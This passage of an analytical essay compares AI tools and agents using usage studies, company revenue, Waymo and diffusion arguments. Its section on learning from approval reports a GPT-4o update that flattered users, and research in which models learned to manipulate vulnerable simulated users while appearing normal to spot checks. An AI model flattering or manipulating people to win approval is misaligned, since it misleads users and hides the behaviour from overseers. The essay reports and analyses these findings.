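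The program can ask for the user's approval before each call. If it stops asking, the model's suggestions become actions, with no change to the model. But developers also train models on complete tasks, for example by giving a reward at the end if all the tests pass. Reading the tax file gets no reward by itself, but it gets credit because it led to a successful repair. Since the objective covers the whole chain of actions, the model itself learns to act toward a result.

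A long task requires each step to be very reliable. If a task takes 50 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 8 percent of tasks. At 99 percent it finishes 61 percent, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 95 percent. These figures are too pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but they help explain why the loop was easy to build in 2020 and became widely useful only years later.

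| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI announces plugins, which connect ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services |
| June 2023 | OpenAI lets outside developers define functions for its models to call |
| October 2024 | Anthropic releases a test version of Claude that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard |
| January 2025 | OpenAI introduces Operator, an agent that uses a web browser |
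| February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code, a coding agent |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases Codex, its own coding agent |
| July 2025 | OpenAI adds an agent to ChatGPT that can browse and work with files |
| January 2026 | Anthropic previews Cowork, which extends this way of working to office tasks |

Codex soon spread beyond programming. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study led by OpenAI, found that people also used it to draft documents, analyze data and handle personal matters such as finances and hobbies. Non-developers were its fastest-growing group of users.

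Chat products and agents overlap. In one week of June 2026, 60.3 percent of Codex turns (a request and the model's response to it) and 21.9 percent of ChatGPT turns included at least one tool call. A single web search before an answer counts as a tool call, so the ChatGPT figure overstates how often people delegated a task.

### Asking, producing and delegating

The largest study of chat use comes from OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to sort messages from consumer accounts without anyone reading them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations and divides the messages by purpose:

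- **Asking** (49 percent): the user wants information or advice.
- **Doing** (40 percent): the user wants an output, such as a draft, a plan or code.
- **Expressing** (11 percent): the user wants neither, as in personal reflection or play.

In mid-2024, ChatGPT users sent about as many "asking" messages as "doing" messages. A year later, 52 percent of messages were asking, 35 percent doing and 14 percent expressing, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. Doing was more common in work messages, at 56 percent, as United Nations University notes in a summary of the study, but more than 70 percent of all messages were unrelated to work.

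"Doing" in this study includes requests such as drafting an email, which the user can then send, change or throw away. In most of these messages, people are therefore still using ChatGPT as a tool rather than having it act for them. In many writing requests, users asked only for changes to their own text. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's economic value comes from supporting people's decisions.

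Newer figures show the same pattern for ordinary chat. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to request an output at work as elsewhere, while asking remains the largest category outside work. But these data cover only individual ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that leaving out Codex and business accounts probably understates technical and business use. When a programmer gives Codex a coding job instead of asking ChatGPT for the code, the messages no longer appear in these data, so the chat figures could look stable even while delegation grew quickly.

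Johnston and colleagues compare the two products directly. The table describes use in the weeks before June 11, 2026.

| Accounts | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Under 1% | 16.5% | 63.9% |
| Organizational | 17.3% | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% | 10.7% |

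The two middle columns differ widely. On individual accounts, the few people who used Codex generated about 20 times as many tokens per person there as the average user did in ChatGPT. An agent writes code, test commands and notes to itself over many steps, so tokens overstate its share of the useful work. User counts understate it, because someone who delegates a day of programming counts the same as someone who asks a single question.

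People also gave Codex longer jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of individual Codex users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6 percent. A classifier estimated these times from the text of the requests, so the percentages reflect work people tried to delegate, whether or not Codex completed it.

OpenAI's own staff switched fastest. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from about 20 to 75 percent within a month in the spring of 2026. This is good evidence that people outside programming can move most of their AI use to an agent. But OpenAI sells Codex, and its staff attended training sessions and had no usage limits, so other workplaces may not switch as quickly.

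Data on Claude show that the model alone doesn't determine how people use it. Anthropic (2026) found that the typical conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of tasks. Among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The product may not cause the whole difference, because people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code.

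In Claude's chat product, people worked with Claude rather than handing over the task in 53 percent of conversations in February 2026, up from 52 percent in November 2025, according to PPC Land. Anthropic reported in January that automated use dominated among developers who connected Claude to their own software. So far, agents seem to be taking over tasks that produce something definite, such as working code, much faster than they are replacing conversations in which someone wants an explanation or advice.

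### Learning from approval

A feed learns from how its users respond to what it shows them. A chat assistant can do the same only if its developer uses those responses in training or to choose between versions. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. To choose between versions, it tests new ones on a small number of users and compares their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they use the product.

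This process went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI began releasing on April 24, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update had added a reward based on users' ratings, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check. For example, the main reward might give an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of 20 percent, the honest answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.72. At 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, so the model's behavior can reverse without a change in either reward.

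OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and the update also changed other things, including how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The release decision is better documented. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

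Later research suggests that other models had the same problem. In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, so a company that selects models by approval or return visits has a reason to keep the flattery.

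Training directly on approval can have worse results. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An average rating or a spot check could easily miss the manipulation. As with the simulated recommenders, the researchers built the vulnerability into the users, so the experiment doesn't show how often such manipulation happens in real products.

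Chat assistants therefore form a closed loop when developers train them on users' reactions, but it is usually looser than a feed's. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas developers may retrain a feed's ranking model on new data every day. Users' ratings were also only one of several rewards, alongside measures of correctness and safety. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the part of training that used ratings was aimed at approval, since it would have produced less flattery if flattery had earned fewer thumbs-up. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it aimed to change what users would want later.

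The company's remedy could introduce that incentive. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. This would penalize an answer that pleases someone today but leads them to quit a good job next month. But it could also reward an assistant for making people dependent on its reassurance, if they kept reporting that they were satisfied. OpenAI also decided to let testers' judgments about a model's behavior block a release even when the user tests look good, a check that doesn't depend on users' approval.

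## How revenue and use divide between tools and agents

OpenAI's staff now produce nearly all their AI output with an agent, but advertising is still a much larger business than coding agents. We can use company accounts for the third quarter of 2026 to test the premise that tools have captured most of AI's value, and the result depends mainly on whether feeds and ad auctions count as tools.

### One quarter's accounts

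| Business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | A year earlier | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's search advertising | $63.4 billion | $56.6 billion | 12% |
| Meta | $64.6 billion | $51.2 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $1.4 billion | 1,127% |
| OpenAI | No quarterly accounts | No quarterly accounts | Unknown |

The Google figure comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and covers "Search and other", mostly ads beside search results. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from ads in its feeds (Meta, 2026). The Anthropic figure comes from the company's amended share prospectus, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail.

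Google's total advertising revenue, including YouTube and ads on other companies' sites, was $82.0 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). The table includes only the search portion because search is the clearest case of a tool. It also leaves out Google's cloud business, which doubled to $30.7 billion because of demand for AI computing. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, so including that business would count some of the same money twice.

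OpenAI doesn't publish quarterly accounts. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that annualized revenue had passed $20 billion, or about $5 billion a quarter, and it has probably grown since. Automated trading, one of Yudkowsky's examples of software that acts on its own, is also missing, because trading firms rarely disclose how much of their profit comes from it.

### Coding agents in Anthropic's prospectus

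Anthropic's original prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* of October 26, 2026, presents both Claude Code and Cowork as agents, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). In one of the prospectus's examples, NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan and write navigation commands for the Perseverance rover on Mars.

The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from agents is harder to establish. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based sales, in which customers pay for the amount of computing they use rather than a fixed subscription. These sales include both companies that build their own agents on Claude and companies that use it as a tool to summarize or sort documents.

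PitchBook (2026) puts Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year, and the investment blog Inter Capital dates that figure to February 2026. Anthropic's total revenue was running at $14 billion a year that month, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so Claude Code accounted for about 18 percent of it.

A reasonable range for the agents' share of Anthropic's revenue is therefore 18 to 80 percent. The lower figure is probably too low, because it leaves out every coding agent that other companies run on Claude. The upper figure wrongly counts all usage-based sales as agents and all subscriptions as tools. Some of the money belongs in neither category. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic attributes 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who broke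 its rules. Some outside experts think many of these customers were querying Claude to train competing models.

### Three ways to divide the money

The next table divides the $144.9 billion combined revenue of Google search, Meta and Anthropic in three ways. The ranges come from the uncertainty about Anthropic.

| Feeds and ad auctions | Tools | Agents | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as tools | $131–142 billion | $3–14 billion | 2–9% |
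| Counted as agents | $3–14 billion | $131–142 billion | 90–98% |
| Left out | $3–14 billion | $3–14 billion | 18–80% |

The agents' share ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on which row is used. OpenAI's missing revenue matters much less, except in the third row. If OpenAI earned as much as Anthropic, $17 billion, and all of it came from agents, the agents' share in the first row would rise to at most 19 percent. If all of it came from tools, the agents' share in the second row would still be at least 81 percent. In the third row, the share could be anywhere between 9 and 90 percent.

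Google's and Meta's advertising businesses could also be classified differently from each other. People come to Google with a question and choose a result, while Meta's feed selects posts without a request from the user. If search counts as a tool and the feed as an agent, agents account for between 47 and 54 percent of total revenue.

The first row is the best guide to the dispute about convergence. Most of the money went to software with a short horizon. Ad auctions and most published feed rankers, including Meta's as of 2024, score one item at a time, so neither looks like an early form of a system that pursues goals over months. But much of this software did not leave the choice of action to a person, since nobody approves each ad or post before it appears, so the revenue supports a weaker premise than the usual one.

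The same advertising revenue can involve both tools and agents. Google has said that more than 80 percent of its advertisers use automated bidding, which is a narrow agent.

### How much of the revenue AI caused

The value of AI to Google and Meta is the difference between what each company earns and what it would earn without AI. For each, this is less than total revenue, because Google would still sell ads if its ranking were a little worse, and Meta would still have billions of users who want to see their friends' photos.

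A 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how ranking affects time spent on Meta's feeds. Participants with the ranked Facebook feed spent 73 percent more time there than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. Removing the ranking therefore cut their time by about a fifth (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). On Instagram the figures were 107 and 84 percent, a cut of about a ninth.

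If ad revenue fell in proportion to time spent, ranking would account for $7 billion to $13 billion of Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is about as much as the upper estimates of what Anthropic earns from agents. The calculation leaves out the AI that chooses and prices the ads, which the experiment didn't change. But people who left the chronological feed could move to other ranked feeds, so each platform would probably have lost less if all of them had dropped ranking at once. Netflix's estimate that personalization saved it more than $1 billion a year, when its revenue was about $6.8 billion, suggests a similar proportion.

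Machine learning's share of search revenue is harder to estimate because it depends on the baseline. Almost all of Google's search revenue depends on ranking, since nobody would use a search engine that listed pages in random order. But the fair comparison may be with the Google of 1998, which ranked pages by links and words and was already good enough to beat its competitors. Compared with that, modern machine learning could account for a small part of the $63 billion.

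Anthropic's customers pay for the AI itself, so its revenue needs less of a discount. It can still be misleading, because usage-based prices reflect how much computing a job takes. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explains that agents take more steps and process more text per task, which raises what customers pay. An agent that reads the same file five times brings in more revenue than one that reads it once. Revenue can also stay flat while the benefit to customers grows. According to the prospectus, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. At that rate, customers have to run 67 percent more tasks for revenue to stay the same.

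### Levels and growth

Over the year to the third quarter, Anthropic added $15.6 billion to its quarterly revenue, Meta $13.4 billion and Google search $6.8 billion. Anthropic had 12 percent of the three businesses' combined revenue but 44 percent of the increase.

The older systems still bring in far more revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In 2025 it was nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times as much as the year before, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). That makes about $38 billion since the start of 2024, and Google's search ads bring in that much within two months. If the premise is about everything AI has earned so far, a few quarters of fast growth barely affect it.

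Profits are even more one-sided. Meta had an operating profit of $13.0 billion in the third quarter, even after a $10 billion charge for its settlement with the states. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, mostly because it rented computers at short notice and matched employees' donations to charity.

Search also shows no sign of shrinking as agents grow. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people clicked 8 percent more ads than a year earlier and that each click cost advertisers 4 percent more, which together account for the 12 percent growth. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. So at the level of whole products, agents have so far added more to the market than they have taken from search.

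Anthropic's growth rate is a poor basis for a forecast. Revenue grew 144 percent from the first quarter to the second and 47 percent from the second to the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would pass Meta's current revenue within a year. If the growth rate halved every quarter instead, revenue would level off at about $26 billion, well under half of Meta's. Price cuts and discounts had already reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The five largest customers accounted for a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, so losing one or two could also change the trend.

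### What people would accept to go without

Search engines are free to use, so ad revenue is a poor measure of what they are worth to their users. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans whether they would give up a kind of service for a year in exchange for a stated sum. Different people saw different sums, and the median value is the sum at which half would accept.

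| Service | Median value per year, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| Online video | $1,173 |
| Social media | $322 |

Google's search ads and Meta's feeds earn about the same, but by this measure people valued search 54 times as much as social media. The undisputed tools, search and maps, therefore compare much better with the feeds on benefit to users than on revenue.

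These choices were hypothetical, and few people have tried going a year without any search engine, so the largest figures are the least reliable. The researchers enforced some choices about Facebook by paying people only after confirming they had stayed off it. The median payment people required to give it up was $48 a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

Even the payments people actually accept to give up a feed can overstate its benefit to them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that college students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while their classmates stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. They used TikTok partly because others did.

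*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) estimates that American users would want an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month. With 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year. The estimate is for 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic released their coding agents, so nearly all of it is the value of chat assistants as tools.

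Users of generative AI valued it at an average of $1,176 a year, about a fifteenth of the median value users placed on search engines in 2017. The two estimates come from different methods and years, and an average is usually higher than a median for this kind of question. Chat assistants can also replace some searches now, so people might accept less today to give up search engines.

No equally good estimate exists for agents. Much of their benefit goes to companies, where it should appear as more output or lower costs.

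### How far agents had spread

Of the nearly 2,000 respondents to McKinsey's survey for *The State of AI in 2025*, 23 percent said their organization was expanding its use of AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said it was experimenting with them. In any single function, such as marketing or engineering, no more than 10 percent said their organization was expanding its use of agents.

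Spending records from 2026 show much heavier use at some companies. In the year ending September 30, more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in revenue, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to Fried, but those companies spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Office workers who don't write code bring in less money, with enterprise customers paying Anthropic an average of less than $75 a month for each one.

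Companies have also found agents expensive. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have cut back because of usage costs. A tool that answers one question has a fairly predictable price, but an agent that keeps trying can run up a large bill on a task it never finishes.

Personal agents reached consumers in the autumn of 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in the roughly six weeks to October 21, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight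 with Meta Muse* (2026).

Muse started fast, but setting up an account doesn't show that someone lets the agent do anything. Google's Gemini app, which people use mostly as a chat assistant, has a billion users, about a hundred times the number who had opened Muse accounts. It would be more useful to know how many purchases the agents make and how many messages they send each week, and how often their owners undo these actions.

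In software, where agents are most common, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Amdahl's law offers one explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the rest of the work on a release took as long as before, an overall speedup of 1.3 times would mean that about 64 percent of the original work was something other than coding, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and talking to customers. The calculation is illustrative, because the 2.8 figure comes from the study's largest effect, a 180 percent increase in activity, and activity is not the same as speed. Some of the additional code may also have little value. In either case, revenue from coding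 agents and counts of the code they write overstate what users of the software have gained.

### The forecast that answers would matter least

In January 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, made a prediction that supports the convergence claim. She said that in a year "answering questions will be the least useful thing AI can do", and that assistants would instead run constantly in the background and act for people on the web and in the real world. The prediction appeared in Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year*.

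Simo was right about the products, since Dots and Muse resemble the assistants in the forecast and OpenAI began selling Dots within nine months. The prediction that answers would be the least useful thing AI could do has a month left to run, but it looks wrong. Outside work, people still asked ChatGPT for information and advice more than for anything else, and few individual users had turned to Codex. If the prediction were right, people with access to both answers and agents would ask fewer questions. Something like that has happened inside OpenAI, but it is an unusual workplace.

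If usefulness means value per use, Simo's forecast could be right about business customers, because a week of programming done by an agent may be worth more than a thousand recipes. But an answer about a medical symptom or a lease can also be worth a great deal to the person who asks. Simo also ranked answering questions below everything else AI does, which is a much stronger claim than saying that agents would become valuable.

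Other executives in the same article expected less of 2026. Ryan Gavin of Slack predicted that companies would create hundreds of agents per employee and leave most of them idle. Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, pointed out that programming suits agents unusually well and called other office work ten times messier. The low spending on office users in Anthropic's prospectus fits Levie's view better than Simo's.

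In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat app, so that a user can ask a question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation. Such a merger may soon make chat use and agent use harder to measure separately, and separate counts of their users less informative.

### Google Maps and Waymo

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool. The corresponding agent is a driverless taxi, which both plans the route and drives it. Alphabet owns both Google Maps and the driverless taxi company Waymo. Google Maps passed two billion monthly users in 2024. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Uber, whose drivers mostly follow a route planner, reported 3.5 billion trips in the third quarter of 2025, or about 270 million a week. Waymo's weekly total is about 0.2 percent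 of that.

The revenue gap between Waymo and Google's advertising is similarly wide. Alphabet reports Waymo within a group of newer businesses that together earned $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 0.6 percent of what search ads earned. After 14 years, the tool in the debate's own example still has more users than the agent, and it also earns more if even a small part of Google's advertising revenue is credited to it.

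But these totals don't show whether customers prefer the tool, because most people live where they can't hire a driverless car. San Francisco is a better test. Waymo's share of ride-hailing spending within its service area there rose from zero in August 2023 to about 27 percent by April 2025, according to data in Bond's *Trends – Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the same year, the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in the city cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber. Many passengers chose the agent even though it cost about 30 percent more. Some may have been tourists trying it once, but novelty is unlikely to explain a share that large.

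This evidence supports the replacement version of the convergence claim better than anything in the history of search or expert systems, because passengers could choose between a competent agent and a person using a tool. But it covers only one city and one kind of trip. Most people who use Google Maps are driving their own cars, and Waymo doesn't yet compete for those trips on price or convenience.

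Waymo's expansion also shows why a good agent can spread slowly. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers. Yet on November 11 California barred its cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. If a route planner sent a driver toward the same closure, the driver would see the police and stop, and the mistake would cause only a delay.

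### Slow diffusion and fast growth

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that delays like this are typical. They separate inventing new AI methods from developing products, people adopting those products, and diffusion, in which organizations and laws change to make good use of them. Methods can improve in months, but they expect diffusion to take decades because it depends on how fast people and institutions change.

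Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as a historical example. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganized the work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower change where errors are dangerous. They cite a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

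Figures on how many people use AI can be misleading about how much work is done with it. A 2024 survey found that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If agents spread the same way, tools and people will keep doing most of the work for a long time, even if a few companies adopt agents quickly.

One objection to the comparison with electric motors is that agents are growing much faster. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold within a year, which is hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades. According to the prospectus, Cowork's early adoption was faster than Claude Code's at the same stage, so the growth isn't confined to programmers.

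Anthropic's growth also came mostly from heavier use by existing customers, who spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. If that figure covers the same period as the twelvefold rise in revenue, those customers account for roughly three quarters of current revenue. This counts against the idea that companies try AI and then use it only occasionally.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument looks stronger when one considers where the growth happened. Programmers can easily test and undo an agent's work, and their own work was already text on a computer, so they had to change little to use agents. Large companies could increase their spending on Anthropic tenfold and still spend less than 1 percent of their expenses on it. The gap between coding activity and software releases is also what one would expect if organizations had adopted a new technology but not yet reorganized around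 it.

Liability may slow the adoption of agents more outside the software industry than within it. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns investors that nobody yet knows when an agent's actions legally bind the company using it, and that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. A software company can usually reverse a bad change quickly, but a bank may have to honor a bad contract that its agent signs. Banks therefore have a good reason to keep using AI as an adviser until courts or insurers settle who pays.
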